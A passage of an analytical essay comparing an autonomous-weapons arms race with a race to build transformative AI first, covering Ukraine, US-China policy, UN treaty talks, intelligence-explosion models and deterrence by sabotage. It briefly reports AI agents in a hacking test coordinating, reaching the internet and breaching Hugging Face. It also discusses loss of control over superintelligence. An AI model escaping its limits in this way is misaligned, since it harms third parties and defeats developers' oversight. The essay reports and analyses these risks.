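Autonomy on one side may still lead the other side to adopt it in response. Defenders can't stop a drone by cutting its link to its operator if it doesn't need one, so they have to hit it. One way is to use an interceptor drone, which benefits from guiding itself as it closes on a fast target. This expectation is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence about jamming.

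Command software is a more direct case of one side copying the other. Ukraine's Delta system, which began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas, now gives Ukrainian forces a shared picture of the battlefield and tracks their drones. Russian military theorists have repeatedly named it as a Ukrainian advantage, and Moscow has "urgently begun building its own equivalent", called Svod, according to CSIS. But Delta isn't an autonomous weapon. Another Russian system, Glaz/Groza, also grew out of requests from troops at the front, who would have wanted such a tool regardless of what Ukraine had.

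#### Why a war is different

This record is a poor guide to a peacetime arms race. Russia and Ukraine know each other's intentions, so the misunderstanding at the centre of a security dilemma plays little part. They also know more about each other's capabilities than peacetime rivals, who may have only a parade, a budget and a few hints to go on. Each side recovers the other's wrecked drones, takes out the processors and learns within days whether its own changes work.

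Holding back is also more dangerous in a war. A Ukrainian unit that refused to use onboard guidance would lose drones, and probably soldiers, within a week, while a peacetime army that waits a year might lose nothing. Armies at peace are therefore likely to react more slowly and weakly to a rival's weapons. They are also more likely to misjudge those weapons, because they can't check their estimates in battle, so a build-up based on a false guess could last for years.

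### The United States and China

The United States and China are the usual example of a peacetime race, and the evidence for it is mostly officials' statements. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, presented it as an answer to China's advantage in mass, meaning its greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. Replicator was thus a reaction to the size of China's forces, and it would have made sense even if China had no autonomous weapons.

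The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced Replicator in late 2025. On 29 April 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Congress that the Pentagon would soon announce a "sub-unified command for autonomous warfare", which would give these weapons a permanent place in the command structure. CSIS wants the group to move faster, citing mainly Russia and Ukraine. It says that Russia is learning from every engagement and that the United States "cannot match that learning rate by deliberating".

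The revised targeting doctrine of April 2026, which sets out how American forces choose what to attack, comes closest to an official statement of the causal argument. A new chapter on the future includes the sentence "The speed of future warfare, along with our adversaries' own advances in AI ..." This sentence combines Work's worry about speed with the premise that rivals' progress calls for a response in kind. The Pentagon has not released the document, but Bloomberg News reviewed it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report.

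The doctrine's wording is only "may require", in a chapter about the future, and doesn't establish that any programme has changed. The doctrine also warns against relying on AI without human oversight and says that AI-enhanced decisions pose "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

A Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the changes to a multi-year process that drew on exercises, wargames and an assessment of future security. Wargames are weak evidence on this question because someone on the American side decides how the enemy behaves. If that person assumes the enemy will automate, the game will tend to show that the United States should automate too. Nobody outside the process can tell whether this happened.

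There is less evidence about China. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" and accused the United States of seeking "absolute military superiority" through innovation in technology and organisation. This suggests, unsurprisingly, that Chinese planners watch American technology closely. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the Chinese armed forces displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and large underwater drones, but spectators could not tell how much these vehicles do without an operator.

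American planners cite their rivals, and Chinese planners probably react to American technology in general. Neither country's record shows it building a particular autonomous weapon that it would not have built if the other had not first built a matching one. Some reaction in both directions seems more likely than none, but the evidence does not establish that the two countries are closely driving each other's development of autonomous weapons.

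### Causes that need no rival

The fourth premise is about what states would have done otherwise, and at least three other causes could explain much of the growth.

Commercial technology is probably the biggest of them. Cameras, batteries, small processors and image-recognition software have become cheaper and better because people buy them for phones, cars and hobby drones. CSIS describes aerial strike drones as "now-commoditized", and Ukraine alone fields around 400 types. Ukrainian intelligence reported that the V2U uses a Chinese-made computer module built around an American Nvidia processor. Armies that can buy such parts will experiment with them whether or not a rival does.

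A shortage of people also gives states a reason to develop autonomous weapons. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, so it benefits from any system that lets one operator manage several drones. Rich countries have a similar reason to use fewer people, because they will go to great lengths to save a crew. After the United States lost an F-15E over Iran on 2 April 2026, the operation to recover its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, according to CSIS. A drone would have needed no rescue, which is a reason to remove people from aircraft even against an enemy with no drones, though this favours remote control as much as autonomy.

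Domestic lobbying can also speed up a state's weapons programs. Companies that make drones gain from larger orders, and many of them, such as AeroVironment and Anduril, also sell software to command their own products. Officials and officers gain from new offices with large budgets. All of them can cite a foreign threat, which makes lobbying hard to separate from a real reaction to a rival. But Anthropic, whose AI the Pentagon uses on classified networks, pushed the other way. It fell out with the Pentagon after insisting that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

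Each explanation implies a different pattern of adoption. If commercial technology is the main cause, states without serious rivals should adopt autonomy at about the same time as states with them. If the main cause is a shortage of soldiers, the states shortest of soldiers should adopt it first. If the main cause is rivals' weapons, a state's programme should speed up after a rival fields an autonomous weapon and slow down when the rival's programme slows.

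The shortage and the jamming together could explain Ukraine's behaviour. The United States, meanwhile, has copied a good deal from Ukraine, which isn't its rival. Dan Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told senators that Ukraine's Delta joins "every single drone, every sensor, and every shooting platform" in one network, and in May 2026 the army ran an event at Fort Carson to make its own systems work together. This copying weakens the case for a simple race between two states, but it also means that a war between two countries can speed up the programmes of others. Rivalry would still play a part, at a later stage, if China's planners then reacted to what the Americans have copied.

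### Whether a rival would match restraint

If one state's autonomous weapons speed up another's, one state's restraint should slow the other down. Nobody has run a clean test of this. CSIS contrasts Russia, which it calls "unburdened by the ethical or regulatory limits the West has", with the United States, whose military has had a policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. But the American policy never banned autonomous weapons, so there was little American restraint for Russia to match.

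UN votes give some evidence of what states would accept. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted at the General Assembly for a resolution urging negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. According to Excélsior, five voted against (the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus) and nine abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The size of the majority is little evidence about an arms race, since most of the 163 have no programme to give up. The US and Russian votes against the resolution and China's abstention matter more. The United States had voted for resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, under the previous administration, so its change of government may explain its vote better than anything a rival did.

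The harder bargaining took place in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. RBC-Ukraine reports that at a meeting in September 2026, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending a draft and removed a requirement that a human check AI-identified targets before a strike. Early in October the United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding agreement.

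The convention's review conference opened on 16 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, wanted to start negotiating binding rules, and about 100 supported binding rules in some form, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, followed the drafting closely and describes it in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). By Thursday evening, he writes, delegates had bracketed the main parts of the text as disputed. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 a.m. both had been removed.

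The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without deciding whether it will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be viewed pessimistically.

Russia and the United States behaved differently in the talks, which matters for whether either would match another state's restraint. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, diplomats told the newspaper that Russia was filibustering while American delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept. The United States also said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that week, but remained reluctant to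 accept a binding treaty. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement.

In Geneva, China was among the states that supported a new protocol or said they would accept one, three weeks after it had abstained in New York. China favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", a position that Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations describes as calculated ambiguity. China risked little in Geneva, because Russia was certain to object. An offer by China to limit its own forces whatever Russia did would be more informative.

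None of this shows whether the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. A government in one would refuse to negotiate, but so might a government that would stop developing autonomous weapons if it trusted its rivals. Distrust would be reasonable, because a rival could sign a ban, keep its remotely piloted drones and load autonomous targeting software when a war began. To verify a ban, inspectors would have to examine the code on each drone and then check that nobody changed it after they left.

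States might find it easier to match each other's limits on how armies use the weapons than limits on owning them. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control, and those designed or used to attack people directly. A rival could at least investigate strikes, although it would often be difficult to prove that software and not a pilot chose the victim. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely. But those lasers were never very important to the armies that gave them up, whereas many drones in Ukraine already depend on onboard guidance to reach their targets.

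Some observers and former officials want to move the talks outside the convention, where Russia would have no veto. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in the 1990s. Most countries joined the resulting treaty, but Russia, China and the United States did not. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, began withdrawing from it in 2025, citing the Russian threat.

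## What it means to race to build transformative AI first

People who speak of a race to build transformative AI first mean a contest that a competitor can lose permanently. Their idea depends on four premises: there is a level of AI ability at which the contest changes, the first to reach it gains a lasting lead, the winner can turn that lead into power over rivals, and the winner can control what it has built.

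Someone who gives each of the four premises a 70 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all four together only about a 24 per cent chance. But a government that thought losing would end its independence might still race on those odds.

### The threshold

The usual candidate for the race's finish line is the point at which AI can do AI research without people. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that beat people at all intellectual work "could design even better machines". He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow.

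By 2026 there was some evidence to go with the reasoning, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects much of it. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American AI companies. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits at the start of 2025. It also reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 per cent early in 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

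The company reported these figures about itself, and lines of code are a poor measure of research. Chan and colleagues also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. But the trend is clear enough that Good's premise no longer looks like pure speculation.

His conclusion is a different matter, because automated research might still run into diminishing returns. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating with no extra people or computing power. Better algorithms affect the search for further algorithms in two ways. They change how hard the next idea is to find, and they make AI systems more capable, which helps with the search. Let *s* be the percentage change in the rate of discovery that comes directly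 from a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms. Let *v* be the percentage by which that improvement raises AI capabilities, and *u* the percentage by which a 1 per cent rise in capabilities speeds up discovery. Progress accelerates by itself if

*s* + *uv* > 1

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *s* = 0.5, *u* = 0.2 and *v* = 1.5. The total is 0.8, so algorithms that are 10 per cent better raise the rate of discovery by only about 8 per cent, and growth slows. If AI becomes twice as useful to researchers, *u* rises to 0.4 and the total to 1.1. The same 10 per cent improvement then raises the rate of discovery by about 11 per cent, and growth speeds up.

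Cunningham and colleagues also try to estimate how close AI research is to self-sustaining acceleration, using an index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI. They calculate that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they put the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. Over a ten-point rise, that would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with the roughly 4 times needed. They think the gain per point has been growing, and they don't rule out that it will reach the threshold soon. The inputs are weak, though. In surveys, technical workers put their own gains anywhere from 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported roughly 4 times for one of its models, and it isn't clear how to interpret either number.

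Chan and colleagues accept that the threshold has not been reached, but they are more worried about what happens after full automation. They cite estimates of the returns to research effort in three subfields of AI. When this number is above 1, growth in the AI workforce more than offsets diminishing returns, and the central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. If those values held and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

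Many things could prevent an intelligence explosion, and computing power seems the most important obstacle. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. It might if small experiments predict well enough what works at large scale. Neither paper claims to settle which is true. Some forecasters are more confident. The AI Futures Project titled its November 2026 update *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, according to the references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

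In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the AI race has no finish line. The space race had one, planting a flag on the Moon, but they see military AI as a continuing accumulation of dangerous capabilities. This is a good objection to much official talk. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, for example, promises benefits to whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem", but a lead in market share can always be lost. The objection is weaker against Good, because his threshold only has to make the leader speed up, not end the contest.

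### How long a lead lasts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term "decisive strategic advantage" familiar, argued that whether the leading project gains such an advantage depends on how fast AI improves. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in a few days, a rival six months behind would not have begun that change by the time the leader completed it. If it took ten years, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

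By 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms had cut the computing power needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 times a year. At that pace, a rival six months behind needs about 1.6 times the leader's computing power to get the same result, which a rich rival could buy. But if the leader's progress became ten times as fast once it crossed the threshold, it would be five years' worth of today's progress ahead when the rival reached the threshold six months later. The rival would then need more than 100 times the leader's computing power to make up the difference. This rough calculation favors the leader because it assumes the tenfold speed-up arrives all at once.

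Even then, the rival is only six months behind in calendar time. Arbel and Tokson point out that competitors will speed up too when their own systems begin to improve themselves. They expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to become the bottlenecks, and think China may have the advantage in some of these. If the leader slows down for any of these reasons, the gap closes. So the leader stays far ahead only if its acceleration continues for a long time, or if it uses its lead to stop the rival from catching up.

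Knowledge also spreads to competitors. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not publish the method. Competitors could still see from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Developers can also learn from a competitor's model through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

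One quick imitation may not be typical, but Scharre's estimate of the American lead over China is also short, at 6 to 12 months. A lead of that length would matter little at today's pace of progress but could matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion.

The argument from leaks has a gap, however, because two of the main channels depend on the leader releasing its model. Competitors can't learn from the success of a system they have never heard of, or train on its outputs. Chan and colleagues observe that companies use their research systems internally first, and that a good deal of automation could happen out of outsiders' sight. A company that believed it was near the threshold would have a strong reason to keep its best model to itself. Spies could still steal the model, and Arbel and Tokson think AI companies' security is often inadequate against state-sponsored hackers, but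 theft is a less dependable way to learn from a competitor than reading its papers.

Arbel and Tokson also concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that make advanced chips. They attribute these leads to factories, capital and know-how that is hard to write down. AI runs on advanced chips, so a lead in computing power may last longer than a lead in ideas.

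### From a lead to power

The best-known case for a national race is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The same year, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

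Both statements appear in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a critique that gives two conditions for such an advantage to exist. Military capability has to jump, because other states could keep up with a gradual rise. The new capability also has to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a state that can still destroy its enemy's cities isn't at that enemy's mercy.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Hendrycks, former Google head Schmidt and Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, suggests how this could happen. AI could find every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or design a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. The paper calls the result a "strategic monopoly", which is close to what Bostrom meant by a decisive strategic advantage. Lesser weapons, such as a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure, would let a state dominate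 others without upsetting the nuclear balance.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome a nuclear power's countermeasures. Arbel and Tokson add that many nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an AI could break into. Neither argument is conclusive, because people are guessing at the abilities of something cleverer than they are. Manufacturing is also an obstacle. Tracking submarines across an ocean would require building and installing sensors, however good the design, and a six-month lead might not be long enough. Cyberattacks need no factories, so they seem the most likely way to use a short lead, but they are also among the methods least likely to remove a nuclear deterrent.

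Many past technologies gave no such advantage to whoever developed them first. In 2023, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, and Allan Dafoe compared AI to electricity, whose military effects came as it spread through whole economies and armed forces. Katzke and Futerman draw on this work to argue that if AI develops gradually, a state can stay competitive without being at the frontier. Adopting AI well would then matter more than inventing it. Scharre's estimate that the American armed forces are years behind the frontier in using AI also supports this view.

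Ding's and Aschenbrenner's arguments assume different speeds of change. The history of general-purpose technologies supports Ding and is a reasonable starting point, but it can't rule out Aschenbrenner's faster scenario because no earlier technology did its own research.

### Rivals who would stop the leader

If a lead in AI would let one state dominate the others, its rivals have strong reason to prevent it. Hendrycks and colleagues base a strategy on this called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival nearing a strategic monopoly would begin with espionage and then covertly corrupt the training of the rival's models. If that failed, it could attack the data centres openly, first with cyberattacks and eventually perhaps with missiles. In their account, every state expects this response, which deters them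 all from rushing to build superintelligence.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states already deter each other from seeking AI dominance through the threat of sabotage, which it calls mutual assured AI malfunction. It therefore opposes an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, arguing that satellites would spot the site and China would not wait for the result. Burying the data centres would make construction take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

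The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published almost the opposite argument. According to this argument, a winner-takes-all prize destroys deterrence, because each side would rather launch an unsafe system than let the other launch first. The United States and China would both enter a "suicide region", where each knows the technology is dangerous but fears the other's success more.

The disagreement is largely about how much a trailing state could see, and how soon. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could spy on most AI companies with little more than one undisclosed flaw in the staff's phones or messaging software. But a spy who reads the messages still has to judge whether a project is about to cross the threshold, which the company itself may not know. Unlike a nuclear attack, which everyone would recognise, the AI development that MAIM is meant to limit is gradual, and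 much of it takes place in data centres that also serve ordinary customers.

Nuclear weapons also protect the leader. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless activity, particularly while many officials think of superintelligence as science fiction. They add that it is unclear whether cyberattacks alone would stop the leader. Either country could become more willing to go to war if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. Sabotage therefore seems more likely to delay a leader than to stop it reliably, and the danger of war would be greatest when the leader was closest to winning.

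### Control of the winning system

A state gains nothing from building a superintelligence if it loses control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues think that losing control is the likely outcome if people let fully automated AI research run at full speed with today's safeguards. But they fear that officials might accept a risk above 10 per cent if the alternative were falling behind. For comparison, they cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who was willing to accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

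Developers already have imperfect control over AI systems far less capable than a superintelligence. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a test of hacking skills coordinated with one another, got onto the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI eventually contained them. Chan and colleagues use the case to show how systems can act outside the limits their developers set.

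Aschenbrenner answered that the danger is itself a reason to race. "A healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", he wrote, because the leader could use part of it to make its systems safe. This is the best argument for racing among those that take the danger seriously. A developer could stop for a year and still be first if it were two years ahead, but not if it were two weeks ahead.

Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan assumes China would not attack first, and that it would then accept American terms or be defeated with bearable losses. It also assumes that the American government would want to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. If the usual lead is only a few months, as the evidence suggests, there would also be little time for that work.

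### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and claim that this is why racing for it is a mistake. A system able to defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and the sudden jump in ability that would produce such an advantage would leave little time to learn how to control the system. If spies can steal the leader's work, rivals keep pace and the race achieves nothing, but if they can't, rivals may attack. Whoever commands the system at home, whether a company, an official or a general, could also overpower the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

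A government might race to build superintelligence even if it recognises the danger. Suppose that American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build it, and a 20 per cent chance that China builds it if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. But if an agreement with good inspections cut the chance of China building it to 5 per cent, holding back would be the safer choice.

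Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the contest as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. Their printed table has the two unequal outcomes the wrong way round, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. With those corrected to fit their description, the payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
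| Race | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, so a state should hold back even if it is 85 per cent sure that its rival is racing.

That is surprisingly little trust, and it assumes that being beaten (0) is hardly worse than a mutual race (1). If being beaten were worth −40 and the other payoffs stayed the same, *p* would have to exceed 84 per cent. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a mutual race is nearly as bad as being beaten, because it risks war and loss of control. If a mutual race were worth −39, with being beaten still at −40, *p* would again have to exceed only 11 per cent.

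The result also depends on the low value they give to winning alone. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) expected that states would face a prisoner's dilemma once superintelligence seemed achievable through a huge engineering project. That would be right if a lone winner could expect to control its system and dominate its rivals safely, so that winning alone was worth more than 10. Which game leaders are in therefore depends partly on how safe they believe the technology is, and an official who dismisses the risk of losing control has a much stronger reason to race.

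Inspections may be harder than Katzke and Futerman expected in 2024, when they argued that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. By 2026 the companies closest to automating AI research were selling AI to the public, so inspectors would have to look inside ordinary businesses and judge how they use their own products.

### Who is racing

In 2020 Levin and Maas estimated that a sprint to AGI would cost about $80 billion a year, the same share of American GDP as the Manhattan Project at its peak. They thought private companies could not spend that much, and took the lack of even multibillion-dollar AI laboratories as evidence that nobody yet believed AGI was within reach. Six years later, according to Chan and colleagues, the frontier AI companies are spending a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, and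 are trying to automate their own research. By Levin and Maas's test, this spending is evidence that some people, mainly companies and their investors, now believe AGI is within reach.

The companies' motives are partly commercial, but being first in a market may not be worth much for long. Arbel and Tokson note that customers switch easily between models and that the laboratories change places on the leaderboards almost every month. A company that expected only a brief lead would still compete hard, but spending so much to automate research makes more sense if it expects the feedback loop to keep it ahead for longer.

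The American government often talks as if it were racing. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Donald Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Pete Hegseth, his defense secretary, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But Hegseth was talking about military AI, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan is mostly about markets, standards and deregulation.

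The government's actions are less consistent. It has repeatedly loosened export controls, and now allows Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture. A government might sell chips to keep a rival dependent on them, but one that was convinced of all four premises would be taking a very large risk by doing so.

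Many analysts think China's policy aims to spread useful AI through industry and public services, not to reach superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that benefit from the story.

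Some evidence suggests that China is racing to build transformative AI. NBC News reported in October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence, and Chinese companies stay close to the frontier, as R1 showed. However, a company that trains on a competitor's outputs is following that competitor, so it is unlikely to build transformative AI first, even if it gets a good product cheaply. Public statements are weak evidence either way, because a government racing in secret would have no reason to announce it.

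There is strong evidence that American companies are racing to build AGI, but little evidence that China's government is. That could change quickly if Chinese officials come to believe that the United States is close to a decisive advantage, because they would then have the same reasons to race that Aschenbrenner gave Americans. American speeches about winning are part of the evidence they have for judging how close the United States is.

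## Telling the two contests apart on hard cases

The table below compares the two contests in their pure forms, which are easy to tell apart. The right-hand column assumes the four premises behind the idea of a finish line are true.

| | Arms race in autonomous weapons | Race to build transformative AI first |
|---|---|---|
| What the winner gets | A military edge over particular rivals, usually temporary | Perhaps lasting dominance over all rivals |
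| When it ends | At no set point, though it can fade, or stop with a war or a treaty | When someone crosses the threshold |
| What second place is worth | A good deal, because a smaller force can still deter and fight | Little or nothing, if the leader keeps its lead |
| Who suffers an accident | Mostly the army's own troops and civilians nearby | Possibly everyone, rivals included |
| How visible progress is | Rivals can count drones but can't see their software | Rivals can see data centres but not what the models in them can do |
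| What would slow it | Limits on numbers and uses, tight budgets, better information about rivals | An agreement to stop short of the threshold, a shortage of chips, doubt that anyone could control the result |

Real contests often match one column in some rows and the other column in the rest.

### Battleships, the Moon and the atomic bomb

Britain and Germany built battleships against each other from about 1898 until the First World War. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which was so much faster and more heavily armed than earlier battleships that it made them obsolete. Germany took about three more years to put a comparable ship into service. Being first didn't win Britain the race, and may have hurt Britain, because it owned far more of the obsolete ships than Germany did. Neither side reached a point at which it had won. Germany began to favour its army in 1912, and when war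 came Britain had about 20 of the new battleships to Germany's 13 or so.

Second place was still worth having, because the smaller German fleet tied down the British one in the North Sea for four years. Accidents mostly hurt the navy that had them. Three British battlecruisers blew up at Jutland in 1916, killing more than 3,000 men, and many historians put much of the blame on British crews who had stacked explosive charges outside the magazines to fire faster.

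The race to the Moon had a finish line. In 1961 John F. Kennedy set the goal of landing a man there and bringing him back before the end of the decade, and Apollo 11 did it in July 1969. The Soviet Union's Moon rocket failed on all four of its test flights, and Soviet officials denied for about twenty years that they had been competing. Winning brought the United States prestige but no power over its rival. The Soviet Union was catching up in long-range missiles at the time, and the landing did nothing to stop it. A race can therefore have a clear end and a clear winner without giving the winner the power over its rivals that people fear in the race to build transformative AI.

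The Manhattan Project comes closest to the race to build transformative AI first. The United States began it largely because refugee physicists feared that Germany would get an atomic bomb first. In 1942 German officials concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and scaled the work back. The Americans didn't learn how far behind Germany was until late 1944, when a scientific team following the Allied armies found German papers in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, because he had joined out of fear of a German bomb. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

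The United States had now crossed a threshold alone, but its monopoly lasted only four years, until the first Soviet test in August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years, but spies helped it catch up. The monopoly also did not let the United States dictate terms. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in mid-1948, the United States had only about 50 bombs, and it responded with an airlift. Five months after the Soviet test, Harry Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, and by the mid-1980s the two countries had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads between them.

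A race to be first can turn into an arms race if the loser catches up. In AI, for example, if a company automated its own research six months before anyone else but then lost its lead, states might spend the following decades arming against each other with far more powerful systems.

An arms race can also become a race with a finish line. In 1983 Ronald Reagan proposed a shield that would intercept Soviet missiles in flight. The nuclear arms race had no finish line, but a shield that worked would have created one, because its owner could have attacked without fear of retaliation. Nobody has built such a shield, but the prospect worried Soviet leaders for years.

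### A weapon that disables all others

Suppose a country could build a device that permanently disabled every weapon its rivals owned or later made. The device would do only this one job and need no general intelligence, so it would ordinarily be called a military technology. But the contest to build it would be a race to be first. It would end when someone switched the device on, and finishing second would be worth nothing because the first device would also disable the runner-up's half-built one.

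Now suppose that rivals could redesign their weapons and recover within two years. The owner might still win for good if it used that time to impose lasting terms, but if it hesitated, it would be back in an arms race, probably against rivals with devices of their own. The United States was in roughly this position in 1945, except that it had too few bombs to disarm anyone.

The risk of accidents can vary separately. If the device had a one in ten chance of also shutting down every power station in the world, a purely military programme would carry the kind of shared risk that people usually associate with superintelligence. If three countries built a superintelligence in the same month and none could use it to overcome the others' nuclear weapons, their contest would look much more like the one over battleships.

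This helps assess the CSIS claim that the first country to build the software layer for autonomous warfare will have an advantage like that of the first nuclear power. Software that coordinates drones doesn't stop a rival from writing its own. The first nuclear power lost its monopoly in four years, so the comparison may suggest a more temporary advantage than CSIS intended.

### General models with cyber skills

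In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CNBC that Anthropic's Mythos model was "a separate national security moment" because it can find and patch flaws in software. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of news coverage, includes the remark.

Judged by its use, a model that finds software flaws belongs with weapons in an arms race. A flaw is useful to an attacker only until the defender fixes it, the defender can use a similar model to find it first, and a rival that falls behind one year can catch up the next. But developers improve this skill largely by making models better at programming in general, which also makes them better at AI research. A government can't easily cap the number of "cyber models" because the same models write ordinary software for millions of customers.

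Accidents can also harm organisations other than the developer. Agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. The American response so far looks more like safety testing than arms control. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary testing run by the National Security Agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That seems sensible for a technology that belongs to both contests, though voluntary testing can't restrain a developer that declines to take part.

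### Frontier models in targeting

The US military used "advanced AI tools" in the war with Iran and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. By that account the tools are not autonomous weapons, but they are still hard to assign to either contest, because some of the models come from companies that are racing to build transformative AI.

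An army may not need a specially built model. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Vals AI, an American evaluation firm, asked leading general models to draw boxes around military targets in computer-generated battlefield scenes, and most did. This doesn't show that the models could choose a lawful target in a real battle, but it suggests that companies trying to build AGI will supply armies with basic targeting skills as a by-product, whether or not any army has asked for them.

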